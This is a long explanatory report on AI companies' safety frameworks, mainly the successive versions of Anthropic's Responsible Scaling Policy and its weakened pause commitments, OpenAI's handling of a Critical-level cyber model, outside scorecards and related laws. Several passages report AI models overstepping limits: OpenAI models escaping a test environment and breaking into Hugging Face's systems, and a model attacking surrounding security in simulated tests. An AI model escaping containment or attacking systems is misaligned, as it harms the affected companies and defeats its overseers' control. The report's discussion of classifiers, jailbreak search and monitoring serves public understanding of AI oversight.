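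In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that testing had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either, since answering questions about biology is a long way from producing a weapon. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people work with real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

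The safeguards had several layers, which Anthropic had outlined in October 2024. It would control who could use a model with weaker restrictions. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, would check questions and answers as they appeared and block some of them. Slower, more thorough checks would follow. Anthropic also planned a procedure for quickly blocking newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the defences. To protect the weights, it planned to grant access only temporarily and only with more than one person's authorisation.

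This is the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic says that having to comply led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, at a reasonable cost to the business. Nobody knows how good the classifiers would have been without the policy, but a requirement that blocks a launch is a strong reason to finish the work. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready when it needed them and it never had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise.

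Anthropic also loosened the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, exempted theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly exempted were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Its reasoning, given in the version notes reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the danger at this level came from many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

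Another change drew more criticism. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that rules would always exist for the next model. It had used this commitment to justify leaving the higher levels undefined. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had dropped the promise. In its notes on version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic explained the change more fully than its spokesperson did. It had found that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining a complete new level each time would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

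The answer has some merit, because Anthropic did look ahead in version 2.1. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and it split the threshold for automating AI research in two. But a threshold is of limited use unless the company has also decided what to do when a model reaches it, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

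### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It contained two lists, one of measures Anthropic planned to take regardless of what its competitors did, and one of measures the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic moved several of its old obligations to the industry list.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
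| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release, subject to the escape clause | Delay only in two defined situations |
| ASL-3 protections | Required for models past the weapons threshold | Still promised, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required of Anthropic at a higher threshold | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that can automate research | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risk of misaligned models to acceptable levels | Recommended to the industry, as a "strong argument" for safety |
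| Overall level of risk | No regular published assessment | A risk report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of dated, non-binding goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and it can't yet do so itself. It does not promise to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

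The old escape clause had already made every commitment depend on competitors. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if others were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Without evidence about competitors, the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one lets Anthropic proceed.

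Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep its unconditional promises.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported in the log of changes that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. A model that could do so would have passed a threshold requiring Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. It kept only a higher threshold for AI research, which Anthropic said in November that it had met. Anthropic did still publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, on the same day as the log entry.

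### The roadmap and the risk reports

The roadmap is a list of safety goals, most of them with target dates. Anthropic says they are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. It hopes a public deadline will push the company as ASL-3 did, but without a pause as the penalty for missing it.

Anthropic (2026) had posted twelve updates by 19 October. Its clearest success was a system that automatically searches for jailbreaks. The goal was to outperform the hundreds of outsiders to whom Anthropic offers rewards for finding them. Anthropic compared the system with these people on eight questions, using three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, taking a day or two where people had taken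 weeks or months. Anthropic finished this work nearly three months early, although it designed and graded the test itself.

Anthropic had less success with other goals. It postponed a study of how its researchers could work under extreme security from May to the end of September, so staff could focus on more immediate security improvements. It then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, having prioritized other work over the physical security in the original plan.

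The main alignment goal was due on 1 October. It called for Anthropic to check systematically that its training matched Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave, and to test its own methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company retired the goal on 19 October. It had done much of the work but had tested its methods less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic said it was considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and it set no new date for the time being. Three weeks later, the company announced that it had met the AI research threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic had listed consistent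 alignment audits in the roadmap among the things it expected to have in place by then.

Risk reports are the more substantial addition. Each one covers every model Anthropic offers to the public and any it uses internally that poses significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk, and must acknowledge any significant risk from its models, even if competitors' models are just as risky. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that others are doing the same, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, must approve it too.

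Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misaligned models as a chain of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that serious unknown misalignment is very unlikely. It supports the latter with four narrower claims about Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments, its training methods and its tests. It also lists ways the whole argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can therefore point to the exact step that seems weak. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, an independent evaluator, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

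Version 3.0 made outside review like METR's compulsory only when a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. It says that it is working towards regular review, but that no organisation has an established way of doing it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four further revisions in under five months:

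- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2, also in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review and gave it a say over who carries it out.
- Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now passes if it lets a well-funded team do without the few hundred specialists in the world who have the necessary expertise.
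- Version 3.4, in July, revised the AI research threshold again. It also required Anthropic to disclose each removal from a public report, while reducing the number of staff guaranteed to see the full text from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200.

In the current text, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases the policy does not cover. This describes the company's attitude, and no outsider could show that it had failed to strongly consider a pause.

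### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason was a collective action problem, in which every company would be safer if all of them slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would lose out. Anthropic wrote that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that it would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

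The argument is strong when a careless competitor is close behind. But any company in the race can make it, including the careless ones, and Anthropic itself judges how careless the others are. If every developer promised to match its competitors' safeguards only after seeing strong evidence of them, they could all keep the promise without any of them acting first. Anthropic says it will try to lead by example, and the outcome depends on whether it does.

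Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think it should have led Anthropic to push much harder for regulation, the obvious remedy when no company can act alone. Anthropic had blamed Washington's preference for competitiveness and growth over safety. Anthropic has since published a set of policy proposals and promised two more, one on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026 and one on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

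Another of Anthropic's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive to decide that a model had not passed a threshold, since declaring that it had would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The zone of ambiguity made this worse, because ambiguous results could easily be read in whichever way suited the company. Anthropic's conduct only partly fits this argument. In 2025 it treated Opus 4 as past the threshold despite the cost, though it could afford those safeguards. The requirements at higher levels were harder to meet. Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that protection against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the security services. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the policy's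 purpose.

Anthropic could also have relied on the escape clause, which already allowed it to proceed if a competitor was careless. Williams and Freund think that would have been worse, because Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot.

### The charge of a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The 2023 text hardly supports the claim that Anthropic had always given this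 warning, since its exception for emergencies was far narrower than the 2024 clause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before the promise came due. He still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another when they need to coordinate. In his view, a company that goes back on a promise should face some penalty even if it had good reasons, and even if the promise was never a hard commitment. In a second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any of it at any time.

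Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. It followed its own procedure for amending the policy, and no one has shown that it trained or released a model while the old rules required it to pause. In that narrow sense, it withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. But a promise to stop at some future point is useful only if the company doesn't withdraw it as that point approaches, and people had reason to expect more of Anthropic. It had written in 2023 that most updates would be incremental, and for two and a half years it described the RSP as a public commitment without mentioning the exception alongside it.

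The complaint was still being made in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, included version 3 in a list of actions that he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claims about itself. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had been costly for the company, such as aggressive filtering of biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive. The decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but they don't show that it would have kept the promise to pause.

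Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, chiefly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the escape clause meant that it had never fully promised to. Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that competitors will copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

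### What an honest weaker promise is worth

Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow in practice. Whether that is true depends on how much harm each promise would prevent if kept, and how likely the company is to keep it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would prevent 100 units of harm and that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause 10% of the time. The promise would then prevent 10 units on average. A more modest set of measures that prevents 15 units, and that Anthropic carries out 80% of the time, would prevent 12, which is slightly better. But if the chance of a pause were 20%, the promise to pause would prevent 20 units on average, which is much better than 12.

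Nobody knows how likely Anthropic was to pause, but the promise made a pause more likely, because a company that has publicly promised to pause has more to lose by going ahead. As Williams and Freund point out, an actual pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act. A risk report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but justified going ahead would not have the same effect.

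A strong promise does harm if it is false and people believe it. A legislator who expects Anthropic to stop on its own has less reason to write a law that would make it stop, and a worried researcher may take a job there expecting the same. Anthropic gave both of them better information by admitting that it would probably not stop alone. The admission helps only if they act on it, and it would have helped more in 2024, when Anthropic widened the escape clause in a footnote.

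Anthropic could have made promises that were both plausible and specific. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its roadmap goals, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Such promises would place little burden on Anthropic, apply regardless of what competitors did, and be fairly easy to check. Anthropic made few of them. The ASL-3 record suggests they would have been worth making, because in that case a firm but manageable requirement led Anthropic to do the work.

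Outsiders now depend on Anthropic to judge, when the time comes, whether to exercise restraint on a larger scale. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei described the training delay of November 2026 as proactive and said it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

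## Safety frameworks across the industry and how outsiders score them

Most of the companies that followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework did so after promising governments they would. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the agreement, which nobody had the power to enforce, each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or release the model.

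METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Not all of them resulted from the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its first on 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit, according to the version history on its *Frontier safety* page. One signatory, the Chinese company Z.ai, signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, and still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

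### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The current versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) share the basic design of Anthropic's early policy, but differ on what happens when a model becomes dangerous.

| Subject | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned models |
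| Thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| When a model crosses the upper threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release; development can continue if the weights are secure enough |
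| Effect of a rival's conduct | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions | Google may count weak safeguards on rivals' models as a reason to judge its own added risk low |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. For AI research, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test for Critical is whether AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 (for example, to about four weeks) and kept it there for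 several months.

Google added the lower of its two levels in April 2026 to start assessing and reducing risks earlier. It also raised the security standard for models that could be misused. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the new standard adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced groups that don't work for a government. But Google can depart from the standard if it judges its security adequate, for instance because other companies apply the same security to similar models.

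The two frameworks treat rivals differently. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only as an exception, after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Doing so must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must disclose it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Google routinely considers rivals when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and it attaches none of those conditions. It reasons that one more dangerous model adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards. This may be true for each company, but if every company acts on it, they can all end up with weak safeguards.

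Outsiders cannot identify anyone at OpenAI or Google DeepMind who could stop a release against the executives' wishes. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group, and says in its report that it is still unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently.

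Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers each danger in turn, with sections on threat models, test results and outside testing. Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of its framework's thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 217 pages and approved of the length, but often could not tell what a score meant.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk, and left the decision to a leadership team. The word "uniquely" makes the promise depend heavily on rivals, because Meta's model is no longer unique once another company's model can help with the same attack. Meta has since added provisions on losing control of a model. The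 Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a fuller account of how threats might arise, but recommends measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether the company follows its own rules.

xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, did set measurable thresholds in its framework of August 2025. One required a model to lie less than half the time in a test of honesty under pressure, so a threshold can be precise and still very lenient. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Without such a procedure, there is little for a rival's conduct to loosen.

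### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI had to apply its rule about Critical models for the first time in August 2026. The previous month, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the unreleased model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

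On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development at that level.

OpenAI suspended internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security requirements. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

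The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Among other things, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. The post also said that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which left about one attempt in twelve for other layers of protection to catch. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the older model attacked the surrounding security systems 56% of the time with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra and told users in its *Safety overview* that it was the company's first Critical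 model.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying adequate safeguards. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had left the standard for Critical models blank and written that it expected to update the text before any model reached that level, but it did not do so in time. It worked out the safeguards while Astra was already in development, then judged them sufficient itself. Anyone who had read the framework as a promise to stop all work on a Critical model would have been disappointed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, praised the clearer structure of version 2 but had already objected that OpenAI hardly specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the text "isn't much of a commitment".

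Still, OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the framework, because the two-week pause followed the break-in and OpenAI would have had strong reasons to tighten security without any framework. It also matters who was applying the framework. OpenAI disputes the report that it dissolved its preparedness team at the end of July, according to an update that The Next Web added to its story.

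OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, but version 2 is still the latest it has published. Its practice has changed in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review between each stage of a model's development and a new requirement for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

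Microsoft has a conventional safety framework and, since September 2026, a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets rules for the models rather than for the company, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's agents worked around the rules in July, when they attacked another company's systems during a test. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. Even a finished code would not replace a framework, because it covers how a model should behave, not what Microsoft will do if the model misbehaves.

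### Three sets of marks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

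One criterion is whether a company has an executive risk officer, a senior person who manages risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. The other eight companies scored zero. The 65 criteria don't count equally, but if they did, each would be worth about 1.5 points out of 100, and Anthropic would get about 1.2 points from this one and Microsoft about 0.4.

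A total of 18% is therefore the sum of many such marks, most of them low. It means the framework leaves out, or mentions only vaguely, most of what the authors would expect to find in a mature industry's documents. It does not mean that a company has dealt with 18% of the danger, or that its models are 82% unsafe.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

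*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight earlier commitments. The companies had made these to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

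Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven hardly develop models, so the commitment did not suit them well. Others may have had good security that they preferred not to describe in public. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which did not require anyone to report on them. They suggest that companies publish an account of what they have done six months after making such a promise. On that timetable, the companies that signed the September 2026 pledge at the White House would need to publish one by the end of March 2027.

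The newest of the three gradings, from the Future of Life Institute, covers nine companies and considers their conduct as well as their frameworks. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026, and graded each company in six areas. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute also sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. The table gives the institute's overall grades and its grades in two of the areas. "Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for the most extreme risks, such as losing control of AI.

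| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Six of the nine companies failed on existential safety, including Meta, whose leaders talk of building superintelligence for everyone. The reviewers gave some credit for Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models, OpenAI's call for international institutions and similar measures, but judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". They objected, among other things, that many of the methods companies rely on, such as reading a model's written reasoning, can reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The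 report also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors.

### How far to trust the marks

The most serious problem with the first two studies is that they score companies on what they write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. In the White House study, OpenAI came first, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. Its Superalignment team had broken up that year amid complaints that it never received the computing power it was promised. One of the study's 30 questions was whether a company advances AI safety research, but a yes-or-no answer can't show how much research the company does or whether it gave its researchers what it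 promised.

A bias towards documents can also work against a company, since SaferAI would give a low mark to a firm that makes decisions carefully but doesn't write down how. But outsiders can't tell such a firm from a careless one, and an unwritten practice is easy to drop under pressure. The written text is the right thing to grade for readers who want to know what a company has committed to do, but it is a poor guide to how safe the company's models are.

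The standards borrowed from aviation and nuclear power are more open to dispute. Those industries developed their methods over decades, partly by studying accidents, so their engineers can estimate how often a component will fail. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate of how likely an AI model is to help someone make a biological weapon. When SaferAI marks companies down for not stating a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, a company could reasonably answer that any number it gave would be a guess. Stelling and colleagues reply that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so the industry may not get the chance to learn from accidents. They add that a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk but hides it in its choice of safeguards. That is a good argument for stating even a rough limit, but it doesn't make the 34% score a meaningful measure of how far Anthropic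 falls short.

The rankings are more useful than the absolute marks. Anthropic's framework came first in both gradings, but it got 34% from SaferAI and a B- from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Some of the difference may come from changes to the policy between the two gradings, but most of it probably reflects how strict each grader chose to be. Small gaps mean little, since OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have been enough for a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks despite never having published one, largely because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. That put them only one step below xAI, which has published a framework.

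Some of the graders are also advocates. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its panel included Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that lobbies for AI regulation. Another reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". SaferAI has a smaller but more direct conflict, since Siméon Campos helped write both the study and the risk management scheme on which its criteria are based. These conflicts don't mean that the marks are wrong. SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can say exactly where. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential and lets them choose their own weights, which makes its results harder to check.

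All three gradings predate OpenAI's decisions about Astra. A future panel will have to decide whether to raise OpenAI's score for delaying a dangerous model or lower it because OpenAI had not yet written the standard it applied.

### The case for rough first drafts

The low marks would not have surprised Holden Karnofsky, who in 2024 had defended these commitments as first drafts. He worried that dangerous models might arrive long before the science was mature. If companies waited until every commitment was well founded, they might have none in place when they needed them.

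SaferAI's results partly support him. On analysing and evaluating risk, where the science is least developed, even the combined best practice of all twelve companies scored only 39%. One would expect a score this low if nobody yet knows how to do this well.

The results for governance are much harder to excuse. The combined best practice scored 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies can name a risk officer, set up an internal audit and say who can stop a release without new science or predictions about what AI will do, and banks have done such things for years.

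Publishing a rough framework is defensible only if the company finishes it before having to rely on it. Companies have a mixed record on Karnofsky's own tests, which are regular revision and progress on open questions. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework in under two years. But OpenAI still had no published standard for Critical models when Astra arrived, sixteen months after leaving that question open.

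A revision can weaken a framework as well as improve it. Stelling and colleagues found cases where companies had made their commitments less specific without clear justification. They recommend that companies log each change and the reason for it, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments. Anthropic keeps such a log, which is one reason critics have been able to describe precisely how it has weakened its commitments.

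### When the law relies on a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the company. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes a similar duty, gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, and creates a state office to oversee the companies.

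The European Union sets more requirements for what a framework must contain. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is optional, but the Act applies either way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

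OpenAI has responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework in California and as a public summary of the one it must maintain under the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains in place. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader in some respects. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation, which the European code requires companies to consider. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

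The legal document has weaker requirements for the most dangerous models. Its top tier for cyberattacks is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold that Astra crossed, but it lacks the instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. California's fines apply to the framework that a company publishes under the law, so OpenAI probably could not be fined for failing to halt work on a Critical model.

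Anthropic also keeps two documents. When it published its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, which could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI gives much the same reason. Keeping the two separate makes sense because legal definitions change slowly and often depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, which is a crude measure of danger. A voluntary policy also lets a company try out a promise without risking a fine if it proves unworkable.

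The drawback for outsiders, however, is that a law that fines a company for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, which would make it hard for a court to find a violation. A company with two documents can also keep its boldest promises in the one that regulators can't enforce. The European approach leaves less room for this, because the AI Office can compare a framework with criteria that the company did not write.

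## Two models held back from release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Safety frameworks are meant to set out in advance when a company will hold a model back, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each held one back without a framework requiring it. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, more than four years before any company published a framework. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not call for it. The two decisions also have people in common, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both later of Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's announcement.

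### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI imagined people using it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords).

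OpenAI therefore published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped to give the field some time to discuss the problem, and promised to return to the subject in six months.

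The press was less tentative. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI had not used in its announcement.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
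|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this quality |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

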